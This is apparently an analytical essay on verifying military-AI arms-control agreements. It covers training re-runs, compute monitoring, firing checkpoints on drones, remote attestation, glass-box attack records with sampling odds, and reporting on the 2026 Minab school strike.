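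The measured rates were 31–49 per cent, 2–4 per cent and zero. The worst result came from an image model, for which 22 of 45 forged runs passed with a tenth of the training missing. In 21 of those, none of the ten randomly picked stretches was fake, so the method missed the forgery by chance. More picks would fix that but would take more work. If only 1 per cent of a run were fake, ten picks would miss it nine times out of ten, and inspectors would need about 300, as in the spot check of labelled images.

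The forgeries in these experiments were also rather crude. Some of the trained checks tolerated errors of up to 84 per cent of the distance that the weights should have moved. A fake that left the weights unchanged still failed, but one that moved them in roughly the right direction might pass.

### Why identical runs differ

The checks need a tolerance because repeating the same training often produces slightly different weights, even when the developer has reported it honestly. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100. Adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

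An AI chip splits long sums among many small processors. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, traced the differences between runs of finished models to the chip type, software version and number of inputs processed together, all of which can change the order of addition. With these fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except in a few programs that add partial results in whatever order the processors finish. In these tests, an operator could make runs repeatable by recording a fixed set of facts about the equipment and one extra number for each pass, the number of inputs processed together.

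These tests did not cover training, where small differences can build up because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. *DASH* (2026) repeated one step of a training calculation ten times and found that the adjustments to the weights differed by up to a few parts in 10,000, but were identical when the software fixed the order of addition.

Developers can therefore remove the discrepancies if they accept slower training, and the slowdown seems to be shrinking. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language model for which anyone can repeat any step of the main training and get exactly the same result, even on a different make of chip, but its core calculations run several times slower than in standard software. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it built software for repeatable training into a far larger system with minimal loss of speed.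 DeepSeek did this mainly to find faults in its own training, so some developers might be able to offer inspectors exact repeatability with almost no extra work. Inspectors would probably still need the same kind of chip to repeat the training.

The alternative is to measure how much honest training runs differ between chips and accept differences within that range. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training on several kinds of chip, recorded how far the adjustments to the weights varied, and rejected any run that fell outside that range. Honest training failed the check less than 0.5 per cent of the time in fixed set-ups, and at most 1.1 per cent of the time when they reused the range for other data and chips. They tried five kinds of cheating, including skipping part of the data and a manipulation designed to stay just within the permitted range, and none succeeded.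 The checks added 14.3 per cent to the computation.

These are good results, but *OVIG* was designed for a commercial setting, in which a customer writes the training plan, supplies the data and hires a contractor to do the work. In arms control, the state under inspection does all of this itself, so a re-run can show only that the state followed its own plan. *OVIG* also does not keep the data secret if a dispute arises, which a defence ministry would be unlikely to accept.

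### What states could install, and when

Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent layers of verification: the chips' own security features, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower schemes, interviews with staff, and espionage. Only the last three are close to ready, since they have precedents and need no new technology. They also work better when many people work on a model, as they do on large ones. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. These three methods would probably work less well on a workshop that adapts a model for a drone, which might employ only five people, all of them loyal.

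The technical layers need more work. Engineers could add taps and sensors to existing chips, but precise monitoring might require one device per chip, so both sides would have to vet millions of devices. One sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. The strongest taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that connects the chips. Many chips already have security features, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features, and hardware flaws are usually permanent. To illustrate the cost of replacement, Baker and colleagues calculate that four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, they cite research grants of $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of monitoring devices and an expected $2 million to $10 million for related work in 2025.

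Harack and colleagues find that states could verify some agreements with existing hardware, such as one to pool AI resources for a shared goal. They estimate that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. That would require specially built monitoring hardware in the data centres and at least one data centre that both sides have checked, where they could test each other's work without revealing it. The estimate assumes, fairly cautiously, that developers can spread training over many small sites, that better algorithms will quickly reduce the compute needed, and that treaties may have to cover secret work by armed forces and intelligence agencies.

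So they do not rule out monitoring a military data centre. One of their recommended practices is to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would at least let inspectors reach the computers without entering an air base. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons, which they rate as "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. A drone is small and mobile, and its owner has strong reasons to keep its workings secret.

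Baker and colleagues' methods cover computing that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. They think states could check rules such as a limit on large models specialised for military purposes, perhaps by restricting the use of weapons data in training, but they add that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow applications. They deliberately exclude small models because inspectors looking for them would have to intrude on ordinary computers, and in a large data centre the computing used for a small model would fall within the measurement error.

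### Small models are easy to check and hard to find

Re-running the training is the only part of the scheme that gets easier as the model shrinks. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a method in which the developer logs how the computer rounded its results, and the checker rounds the same way. The method produced identical training on three types of chip, including the full training of an image model with 23 million weights, more than twice the size of the tank recogniser imagined earlier.

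Keeping records for such models is also fairly simple. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a prototype that trains image classifiers for its users and issues a signed record with hashes of the files. A state could run a similar system for its weapons developers, if they trained their models on it.

*ReplayAudit* (2026) gives an idea of how long an audit takes when developers adapt a model instead of training one from scratch. In its test case, the developer kept the seven billion weights of a language model fixed and trained a small added set. The training took about six minutes. An audit that re-ran randomly chosen steps took about two and a half minutes, including the time to load the model and check the data. Sampling saves so little time here that inspectors might as well repeat the whole run. They would then check every step without needing intermediate checkpoints or a random draw, and even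 arithmetic several times slower than normal would add only minutes.

This makes complete retraining the cheapest check for a typical target recogniser, and probably the most convincing one. It would show that the submitted model came from the data the state declared. If that data contained no pictures of people labelled as targets, inspectors could be confident that the developer had not trained this model to recognise people as targets. But the state chooses which model to submit. To rule out a second recogniser, inspectors would have to account for every computer capable of training one, which the rest of the scheme cannot do for small models.

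### Monitoring military computers only

Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, propose limiting the scheme to military AI, which they define as systems that a country's armed forces develop, operate or use. They acknowledge that limits on computing for general-purpose AI are contentious because such limits could hamper innovation, invade privacy and concentrate power. A system that covered only military AI might avoid many of these problems. Participating countries would build tamper-resistant equipment to monitor how much compute goes into developing military AI, much as nuclear sites are monitored, and could eventually agree on ceilings.

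The proposal works only if compute is a reasonable measure of danger. Fujimoto and Benz hypothesize that risk follows compute more closely in military applications than in AI generally. They do not report a test of this hypothesis, but they ask other researchers to test it by examining how computing resources affect the abilities of autonomous weapons, tactical decision-making and strategic planning.

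The answer may well differ among the three. Strategic planning requires broad knowledge and long chains of reasoning, so armed forces are turning to the largest models for it. Fujimoto and Benz point to partnerships between arms manufacturers and leading AI companies, and to American plans to use AI to sort information for commanders. More compute could plausibly make such systems more capable and more dangerous. A drone that recognises a vehicle and dives into it is at the other extreme. Its danger depends more on how many drones an army has, what they carry and whether a person approves the attack than on how long its model was trained.

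Researchers could test fairly directly whether a ceiling on training compute would limit how well drones recognise targets. They could train a series of recognition models, each with ten times the compute of the last, and measure how well each finds targets in new surroundings. If performance levelled off after a few hours of training on one chip, an effective ceiling would be too low for inspectors to enforce. If performance kept improving up to the compute of large data centres, a ceiling would limit the most capable models, though better algorithms would gradually weaken its effect.

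Military AI is also hard to separate from civilian AI, even for the larger systems. Fujimoto and Benz themselves list this among the obstacles to verification, and compare it with biology, where the same difficulty helped to prevent a formal inspection system. A company can train a general model in a civilian data centre, outside the proposed monitoring, and an army can then adapt it with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Unless the rules counted the company's compute towards the army's limit, a ceiling would restrict only armed forces that train their own large models from scratch.

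## The case for inspecting the weapon before it is used

An inspector who can open the finished weapon needs to learn only what the model on board can do, not where the state trained it or how many others it trained in secret. In 2021 Mittelsteadt proposed a way to check this while leaving most of the weapon closed. The inspector would establish only whether a drone or other machine contains AI, and which of the machine's functions that AI could control.

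Mittelsteadt proposes that inspectors open only the part of a system that releases the weapon and trace where that part's orders come from. Many experts had assumed that inspectors must read all of a weapon's software to learn anything, because any unread file might hold a program that fires the weapon. No defence ministry is likely to agree to a full reading.

### Following an order to fire

Mittelsteadt divides a weapon's subsystems into quarantine zones and verification zones. Quarantine zones stay closed, and inspectors assume they contain AI until someone proves otherwise. The operating system, which coordinates the other subsystems, would normally be in a quarantine zone because states guard it closely. Verification zones are open to inspection, so a state would keep its secret technology out of them. A checkpoint separates each verification zone from everything else, using an interface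 that accepts instructions only from approved sources.

Suppose a drone carries a missile and the tank recogniser from the earlier examples. The recogniser, the navigation software, the radio and the operating system are in quarantine zones. The missile's release mechanism is in a verification zone, behind a checkpoint. An attack might then go like this.

1. The recogniser finds a tank and draws a box around it in the video that the radio sends to the operator.
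2. The operator decides to attack and presses a button. The control station adds a digital signature to the order, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.
3. The drone's radio passes the order on. It cannot change the order without spoiling the signature, so inspectors do not have to trust the radio.
4. The checkpoint confirms that the signature is valid and the order is new, then lets it through to the release mechanism.
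5. If the recogniser sends an order to fire, the checkpoint finds no valid signature and discards it.

The signature is one possible design, since Mittelsteadt specifies authentication and controlled channels but leaves the details to engineers. The inspector reads the code of the checkpoint and the release mechanism, and confirms that the release can be reached only through the checkpoint. If an order to fire could come from a quarantine zone, the drone fails the inspection, whether or not that zone contains a model. The inspector also has to examine the control station, because a program there could sign orders without anyone pressing the button.

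Where the design allows, a simpler solution is to run no wire from the recogniser to the release mechanism, so that the recogniser can't fire the missile.

Mittelsteadt also describes a "centaur checkpoint", which sorts instructions by type. It might let a navigation model send target coordinates to the weapon but block the same model from sending the order to fire. This would preserve some of the AI's military value, but it leaves unclear how much the human still decides. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of researchers who want such weapons banned, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) ask whether an operator whose machine offers a single target can "just say 'Go'". They propose a much stricter standard, under which the commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's recognition of the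 target. A centaur checkpoint could show that a person gave the order without showing whether they had this information.

### Fitting a checkpoint to a real drone

Mittelsteadt admits that engineers probably cannot divide many current weapons this way, because their subsystems are too interconnected. Forcing every instruction through one point could slow the weapon down, and opening part of its software could help hackers. Mittelsteadt therefore expects states to introduce checkpoints gradually, as they develop new systems, and notes that arms control has required slow technical work before. In 2021 the United States was still destroying its chemical weapons, 24 years after the treaty banning them took effect.

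A more recent experiment suggests that adding a checkpoint to an existing drone may be easier than that. In *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks*, Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) ran two widely used autopilot programs, ArduPilot and PX4, on seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers have mathematically proved that it keeps programs apart. They put the radio and network software in one compartment and the autopilot in another. A monitoring program checked each command before it reached the autopilot. It rejected, for example, an order to open the parachute while the drone was climbing.

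The average delay of a message rose from 3.4 to 4.1 milliseconds with ArduPilot and from 1.0 to 6.9 milliseconds with PX4. Even the larger increase is trivial for an order that a person has to give, since a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers about 12 centimetres in the extra 5.9 milliseconds. The added memory use was a greater burden, with ArduPilot needing more than twice as much as before and PX4 about 50% more.

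Amorim and colleagues tested all this in simulation, and their aim was to protect the drone from attackers rather than to help inspectors examine it. They assumed an attacker might control the ground station and the drone's network software, but not the autopilot. A state under inspection, however, controls everything on the drone, including the core that separates the compartments.

Drones that crash into their targets pose a more basic problem, because they have no separate release mechanism. When a pilot picks out a truck and a model steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, the model carries out the attack by steering. A checkpoint could keep the warhead unarmed until a person approves the target, but once the warhead is live, the checkpoint would not stop the model from steering into something else. Moving the steering into the verification zone would not help much, because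 inspectors would then have to examine the unreadable weights that Mittelsteadt's method is supposed to avoid. A checkpoint that required a human order at the last moment would defeat the model's purpose, which is to finish the attack after jamming has cut the radio link. The proposal is therefore much better suited to drones that fire or drop munitions than to the one-way drones that Russia and Ukraine use in such large numbers.

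### Looking for AI chips

If a state refuses to show any software, Mittelsteadt suggests inspecting the hardware. The inspector opens a subsystem and looks for chips designed to run models. These chips do many multiplications at once, work with less precise numbers than ordinary processors, and often have memory nearby to save time. If the firing subsystem neither contains such a chip nor connects to one, a model probably does not control firing. Mittelsteadt expected this test to become more useful, citing a forecast by the consultancy McKinsey that specialised chips would make up 70 per cent of the chips in AI systems within about five years.

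Even so, Mittelsteadt called the method blunt and recommended it only as a first pass, since an ordinary processor might be enough for a small drone. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, accepts that an AI chip does not prove a weapon is autonomous, but argues that the absence of one would be strong evidence that the weapon is not.

The point about finding a chip has probably become more important, because the same chip can keep a drone on a target that its pilot chose. If an army fits such chips to many of its piloted drones, an inspector learns very little from finding one.

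The absence of a specialised AI chip is weaker evidence than Kallenborn suggests. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026), in *VECODI*, ran an image classifier on a microcontroller, a cheap general-purpose processor of the kind used in household appliances, with 192 kilobytes of ordinary working memory. The model took up 76 kilobytes and needed about 1.2 seconds for each image. A drone flying at 20 metres a second would cover more than 20 metres in that time, so the model is too slow for chasing a moving truck but might be fast enough for a parked one. A model this small would probably identify military targets poorly. But many processors are far faster than this one without being specialised AI chips, and some phone processors have a section for running models on the same piece of silicon as everything else, which an inspector could not identify by looking at the board.

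It might work better for inspectors to confirm that the release mechanism contains only permitted parts than to try to recognise every prohibited chip. States could agree to permit only plain wiring, or a processor too small to run any useful model.

### After the inspector leaves

Gubrud and Altmann do not believe that inspection before use can settle whether a weapon is autonomous. In their 2013 paper, they call it "virtually impossible" to verify that software has no autonomous option. A drone that may legally find, track and rank targets but must wait for a person's approval to attack already has nearly everything it needs to attack alone, and changing one software setting could remove the wait. They also expect armed forces to consider the necessary software search far too intrusive.

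Altmann (2024) adds in *Verification Is Possible* that even if inspectors were allowed to read the whole control program and found nothing forbidden, the state could load a different version soon after they left.

The size of modern drone fleets makes this worse. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have both built and fielded more than a million drones. At one hour per drone, inspecting a million would take 500 people a year. Inspectors could take a random sample instead, but their findings would hold only until the next update.

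Mittelsteadt acknowledges that a state could change the software immediately after an inspection, and suggests several safeguards. The most practical is to compare hashes of the code from one visit to the next. Frequent retraining would change a hash of the whole system, but inspectors could hash only the verification zone. Retraining the recogniser would not alter the code of the checkpoint and the release mechanism, so their hash would still match. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device on the weapon that periodically hashes the code and broadcasts the result, but concedes that this would be somewhat invasive.

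Mittelsteadt acknowledges that someone might break the hash function and alter the code without changing its hash, but rates this as immensely improbable. A more practical problem is that a hash is only as reliable as the computer that calculates it. A drone under its owner's control could report the hash of the approved program while running a different one.

Anti-tamper techniques make software slow and expensive to alter. One of them, obfuscation, scrambles a program so that it still works but people can't easily read it. Inspectors could keep a scrambled copy and compare it with the weapon's software later. But Mittelsteadt cites an estimate from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that an expert could undo the best techniques of the time in only about a day. Because a scrambled copy still runs, its holder could also study what the program does and look for flaws to exploit. Mittelsteadt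 considers it less secure than a hash. Anti-tamper techniques also fit arms control poorly, because engineers usually develop them to protect a weapon's owner from outsiders. In arms control, the owner might make the change, and the owner has the original code.

Mittelsteadt's last suggestion is to monitor the faint electromagnetic signals that electronics give off as they work, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor on the drone would learn the approved software's usual patterns and raise an alarm when it detected an unfamiliar one, without having to read any code. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

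Mittelsteadt says that ageing circuits, power lines, radar jamming, and the varied data that learned models process could all cause sensor errors. Jamming is routine in drone warfare in Ukraine. Even without such interference, Kimpson's current probe raised a false alarm on a single chip running known work. Mittelsteadt argues that an imperfect sensor is still useful because an alarm would only lead to another inspection. That is reasonable in peacetime, but an army at war is unlikely to ground its drones every time a sensor goes off.

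### Remote attestation

Since 2021, engineers have made more progress on the question of who calculates the hash. In remote attestation, a protected part of a chip reports which software the device holds. *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Joia Neto, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The inspector's computer sends the device a fresh random number, which prevents the device from reusing an old report. The protected part, which the device's other software cannot alter, reads the program memory, combines it with the random number to produce a report, and authenticates the report with a secret key. The inspector then compares the report with the expected result.

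This establishes which program is in memory, but not whether that program produced a particular result. To show that too, the protected part can start an approved function, watch it run and sign the output only if nothing interfered. Earlier versions generally had to suspend all other work while the function ran, which is hardly acceptable on a drone that must constantly correct its balance in flight. Joia Neto and colleagues removed this restriction on a microcontroller with a common real-time operating system. The approved task took 10.6 to 19.8 per cent longer when no other tasks competed for the processor, and up to 26.8 per cent longer when eight did. A checkpoint could easily tolerate this delay because it has little to do until someone orders an attack. Inspectors would have to trust only 569 lines of code, which they could realistically read.

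Kiri and colleagues applied the same idea to a learned model. Their microcontroller took a picture from a camera, classified it, and signed a statement identifying the model that produced the answer, without revealing the picture. The protection added 0.83 milliseconds to a calculation of about 1,161 milliseconds, and signing the statement took another 230 milliseconds. In a test with ten camera images, each took about 1.4 seconds, almost the same as without the protection. However, the system stops the processor from doing anything else while the model runs, so a drone would need a second processor to stay in the air.

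These experiments used a general-purpose development board, and fleets of drones are harder to manage. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes several attestation methods for drones and swarms, but *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) still lists lightweight methods and fleet-wide checks as topics for future research.

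Attestation can also miss parts of the drone. In *Aircraft Hardware Identity*, technical documentation from the drone company DroneUp, the attested items include the firmware, the program that starts the computer and the core of the operating system, but not the flight-controller chip or the radio's own software. An inspector could therefore receive a valid report from the main computer and still know nothing about another processor on the same board.

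Timing is another weakness. *Evolution of Remote Attestation* (Wegscheider, Hilbig and Schreck, 2026) reviewed 110 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most still relied on fixed evidence such as program files. Methods that check software at a single moment leave a gap before use in which someone can change it. Altmann's objection applies here too, but the gap could be much shorter. Inspectors might return to a base once a year, whereas a drone could answer a challenge over a cable minutes before take-off.

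The greatest obstacle is that this research assumes a different opponent from the one in arms control. Kiri and colleagues trust the supplier of the model and exclude physical attacks on the chip. Joia Neto and colleagues defend an approved program against other software on the same device. In arms control, the state that might cheat supplies the model, owns the drone and may have made the chip. Attestation would be convincing only if both sides trusted the chip, nobody could remove or alter it without leaving traces, and inspectors had checked that no wiring bypassed it. Neither experiment tested any of these conditions. Cost is probably a smaller problem, since both used a cheap type of processor.

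### Which rule the inspector is checking

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (2014), Gubrud reports the common remark that inspectors need access to all the software, then proposes a way around it. Mittelsteadt nevertheless cites Gubrud as an example of that belief. Gubrud writes that a ban on autonomous weapons "as such" may be impractical to verify, but that states may be able to verify a rule that a human must control each use of force. Gubrud and Altmann would check compliance with that rule after an attack, using records of it.

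Specifying the rule resolves much of the disagreement. If a treaty said that no drone may contain software capable of attacking alone, Gubrud and Altmann would be right that inspectors could not confirm compliance, and Mittelsteadt's proposal would not help. Mittelsteadt assumes that the closed zones contain AI. The checkpoint supports a narrower rule, that no AI on board may be able to trigger the weapon. Inspectors can check this without searching the whole system for hidden attack software, because such software cannot trigger the weapon without a route to the release.

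Altmann's point about later changes applies to both rules. If the checkpoint is a program, the state can replace it, and attestation helps only if the underlying chip is trustworthy. A checkpoint made of fixed circuits would be harder to bypass, because technicians would have to open every drone and change a part. For a large fleet, that would take weeks or months and leave traces that inspectors could look for. This would restore some of the warning time that Nitze's test requires and that software updates take away. The checkpoint would not show that a human controlled any particular attack, so the records that Gubrud and Altmann want would still be necessary.

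Their method also depends on inspections before use. Inspectors would have to visit regularly to confirm that the recording devices on the control stations and weapons were properly installed and working. Neither proposal would work, therefore, if a state refused to let anyone open its drones.

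## The case for checking human control after each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 that inspectors examine attacks instead of weapons, because a software update can add an autonomous mode as soon as inspectors leave. Their treaty would still ban autonomous weapons. It would also require an accountable person to select each target and order each attack by an uncrewed weapon, and this is the rule inspectors would check. States could keep drones that carry learned models, but they would have to record every attack, keep the recordings and hand some of them over later.

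Altmann, who restated the scheme in 2024, says inspectors should wait until after an attack because watching it live would be too intrusive and could give an enemy information to use in the fighting.

The scheme depends on the glass box, a recorder whose hardware and software anyone can examine. For each attack, it holds only a time and the hash of the attack record, so the video and other data stay with the state.

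### One attack from order to audit

Suppose a drone carries a missile, and its tank recogniser marks a vehicle. The state has already registered the drone with the treaty's inspectorate, and inspectors have checked two glass boxes, one at the control station and one on the drone. The operator and the commander, who may be the same person, have each inserted a physical key that carries their identity code, and the drone will not fire without the keys. The keys identify the officer answerable for the attack but don't prove who was at the controls. Gubrud and Altmann accept that tying a command to a particular person is difficult, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

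An operator selects a vehicle at 14:02:31 and orders a missile launch at 14:02:40. The station has an ordinary recorder, which the state keeps. It stores everything from just before the selection until shortly after the order, including the video and data on the operator's screen, the commands, the identity codes, and a camera view of the console with the operator's hands on the controls. An inspector who later watches the recording can see what information the operator had and how long they looked at it, but not whether the information was correct.

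The station then calculates a hash of the record, and its glass box stores the hash with the time of the order. This commits the state to one version of events. That version could be false, since a staged video can be hashed too. But the forger would need to have the fake ready within moments of the attack, and it would have to be consistent with the drone's own footage. The state might fool an inspector once by reusing old clips of an operator's hands, but inspectors who compared many records would probably notice the repeats.

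The missile leaves the drone at 14:02:41. The drone's glass box detects the launch, either with its own sensor or through a signal from the drone, and stores the time and a hash of the drone's data. The box's own sensor is safer because the state controls the drone's signals. This second entry shows that the drone fired at that moment, but not who or what decided to fire.

To connect the two entries, the station sends its hash and time over the ordinary radio link, and the drone's glass box also stores them. Inspectors who find the station's hash in the glass box know that this drone was in contact with this station around the time of the attack. They also compare the times, because an order given after the launch cannot have caused it. Even an earlier order might not have caused it, because a dishonest state could let the drone choose its own target and have a program at the station issue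 an order one second before the launch.

Comparing the times also requires accurate clocks. An ordinary quartz clock can drift by about 20 parts in a million, or 1.7 seconds a day. If the two clocks drifted in opposite directions, they would be about 3.5 seconds apart after a day, and a launch that followed its order could appear to come before it. Technicians could synchronize the clocks before each flight, which would keep the difference to about 0.7 seconds over five hours, just small enough for this example.

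Inspectors collect the contents of the glass boxes on regular visits. For more frequent access, Altmann suggests that the state gather the codes on a national server from which the inspectorate can download them. Until the inspectorate has its copy, the check is reliable only if the glass boxes are tamper-proof, because a state that could rewrite a box between visits could replace the hash and the record together. Frequent downloads would give the state less time to do this. Altmann considers the codes useless to a thief. This is true of the hashes, but the times would reveal how often an army was attacking and when, so an army at war might insist on a delay before each download.

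Months later, but probably within a year or so, the inspectorate asks for the records of the 14:02 attack. It hashes the files it receives and compares the results with the codes it already holds. If they match, nobody has altered the files since the attack, and an inspector can watch the video and judge whether a person was in control. If they don't match, or the state has no files, the state has failed in its duty to keep records. It may have hidden an autonomous attack or lost a hard drive.

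Gubrud and Altmann would let the state reveal only selected details of the record. If the state made a single hash of the whole record, inspectors would need the complete file to check it. The state would therefore have to hash the parts separately. It could then show the operator's hands and the times of the commands without revealing the quality of its cameras.

### How many attacks to check

Nobody would review every attack in a long war. Gubrud expected inspectors to investigate suspicious events and perhaps also examine a quota of attacks chosen at random.

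Suppose an army has recorded 1,000 attacks, 20 of which broke the rule. If inspectors choose 50 at random, they have about a 64.5 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. The first pick misses with probability 980/1,000, the second with 979/999 if the first missed, and so on. Multiplying the 50 fractions gives a probability of about 0.355 that every pick misses, which leaves 0.645 for picking at least one. The table gives the same calculation for other sample sizes and for an army that broke the rule only twice.

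| Records examined out of 1,000 | Chance of picking a violation if there were 20 | Chance if there were 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33.5% | 4% |
| 50 | 64.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 88% | 19% |
| 140 | 95% | 26% |
| 200 | 99% | 36% |

Random checks are good at finding frequent violations but often miss rare ones. When violations are frequent, the total number of attacks hardly affects the chance of finding one. If an army made 100,000 attacks and 2 per cent broke the rule, a random sample of 50 would have about a 64 per cent chance of including a violation. If only 20 of the 100,000 broke it, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent.

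Checking the records is modest work compared with opening every drone in a fleet. An inspector who spent two days on each record would need a little more than a working year to get through 140.

Inspectors may sample a false record without being able to show that it is false. If a careful forger leaves enough flaws for inspectors to expose half of the false records they examine, the chance of catching at least one of 20 violations with a sample of 50 drops from 64.5 to about 40 per cent. If they can expose only one in ten, it drops to about 10 per cent. Inspectors may also mistake an honest record for a violation. If equipment faults spoil 2 per cent of honest records, a sample of 50 will contain on average about one spoiled honest record and one real violation. An inspector who finds a single bad record would have little reason to suspect a violation rather than a fault, or the reverse,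 and would need to ask for more evidence.

Inspectors can choose attacks to check more effectively by following up suspicious signs than by picking at random. Altmann mentions two signs of autonomous attacks: reactions too fast for a person, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than the army could plausibly have operators for. If 40 drones turned towards 40 separate targets within two seconds, inspectors could request all 40 station records and count the operators. Witness accounts and online footage would provide other leads.

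Gubrud argued in 2014 that the prospect of such an inquiry should deter states from using fully autonomous weapons. That seems reasonable for an army that would use them repeatedly, since the odds of exposure grow with each attack. It is much less convincing for a state planning one surprise attack on an enemy's air defences. An audit that begins months later would fail Nitze's test, because the attacker would already have had the benefit. The 2013 paper partly concedes this, since it considers the scheme sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at non-strategic military targets but says that strategic threats may need stronger measures.

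### Weapons that leave no record

The scheme works best for a drone that fires a missile and flies home. A one-way drone destroys itself along with any glass box on board, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the station before it hits, and that the station calculate and store both hashes.

That preserves the data but makes them much less valuable as evidence. In the ordinary scheme, the drone's glass box gives inspectors a second record from a separate device, whereas here the same people at the same station hold both records. The data also stop when the radio link does, so if jamming cuts the link over the last few hundred metres, the record will lack the part of the flight in which a learned model was steering.

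Inspectors could make up for some of this by counting drones. Suppose an army registered 10,000 one-way drones, has 4,000 left and presents records of 5,200 attacks. That leaves 800 drones unaccounted for, which may have crashed, lost their signal or attacked something without a record. In a war with heavy jamming, such a gap would be normal, so a state could hide a few hundred autonomous attacks in it.

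A lost link can also make a reusable drone's record misleading. In the 2013 design, the station sends its code to the drone immediately after the attack. If jamming starts after the attack but before the code arrives, the drone's glass box will contain a launch and no station code, just as it would if the drone had attacked on its own. One remedy would be to include a hash of the record so far in the order to fire, so that the drone could not receive the order without storing the hash. The treaty would then need to specify how long an order remains valid. A pilot may approve an attack on one truck, and the drone may lose contact, miss that truck and find another ten minutes later. If it attacked the second truck, the stored order would be genuine, but no person would have chosen that target.

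Weapons that the state never registered are a more serious gap. Random checks draw from the list of recorded attacks, and an attack by a drone without a glass box is never recorded, so checking a larger sample would not find it. Inspectors would have to rely on wreckage, witnesses and visits to bases, where they could look for drones without boxes. If they found wreckage from an unregistered drone after an attack, they would still have to establish who launched it. For fleets as large as Russia's and Ukraine's, a register would be hard to keep accurate even if the owners were honest.

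Some defensive weapons have to fire faster than a person can decide. Altmann would exempt systems such as the US Phalanx, a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles at close range. Under the conditions in the 2013 paper, the system should protect a place or vehicle with people in it, a human must supervise it, and it may never engage people automatically. It must also leave as much time as possible for a human decision. If a radar detects a rocket 12 seconds before impact and the gun has to fire 5 seconds before impact, the operator gets up to 7 seconds to decide, and the gun fires by itself only when that time runs out.

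A glass box could record when someone switched on the automatic mode and when the gun fired. Inspectors would also need the radar and camera data to check that the gun fired at a rocket and not at a crewed boat. Gubrud and Altmann do not expect narrow, clearly defined exemptions to be particularly hard to verify, though in 2024 Altmann still listed these systems among the subjects for further study.

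### Approval without judgement

The easiest way to defeat the scheme is probably to follow its rules without exercising real control. A state could have an operator press the button whenever the model proposes a target. The keys, hashes and times would all be genuine, and a person would have pressed the button each time.

Gubrud and Altmann anticipated this and suggested rules for the console. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to start the attack, with the system prompting for confirmation. A commander without enough information to judge the target would have to hold fire. Such rules make an absent-minded attack less likely, but a tired operator could still take both actions every time without judging the target.

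The attack records would contain better evidence of human control than the button presses alone. An operator who approved 200 targets in an hour spent an average of 18 seconds on each. If the operator also rejected none of the model's proposals, an inspector would have good reason to doubt that anyone was judging them. A treaty could set a standard, such as a minimum time per target or a requirement that armies test in exercises how often operators reject deliberately wrong proposals. The standard would be crude, because an experienced officer makes easy decisions quickly.

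The strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab shows how much can go wrong before anyone launches a weapon. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, including 123 children. It also reports that the commander of US forces in the region told Congress the incident "correlated" with an American strike but did not accept responsibility.

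American forces were using a targeting program called the Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, and identified which unit was best placed to strike a target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) adds that it can suggest targets and reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the program helped the attackers strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

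Accounts differ on whether Maven contributed to the error at Minab. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a military inquiry's preliminary findings that the school building had once been part of the naval base next door, and that officers had set the coordinates using outdated intelligence that still labelled it a military target. Officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Albergotti's sources also blamed human analysts, and said the compound had probably been on a target list compiled over decades. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but that nobody acted on the note because the systems holding the information were not connected.

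Later reporting describes a larger role for the software. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources said that Maven had recommended the site using the outdated record and that some headquarters staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, treat Maven's use of stale data as the likely cause, but the published evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The reporting supports the claim that the software played a role in the campaign and perhaps passed an old database error to the people who approved the strike.

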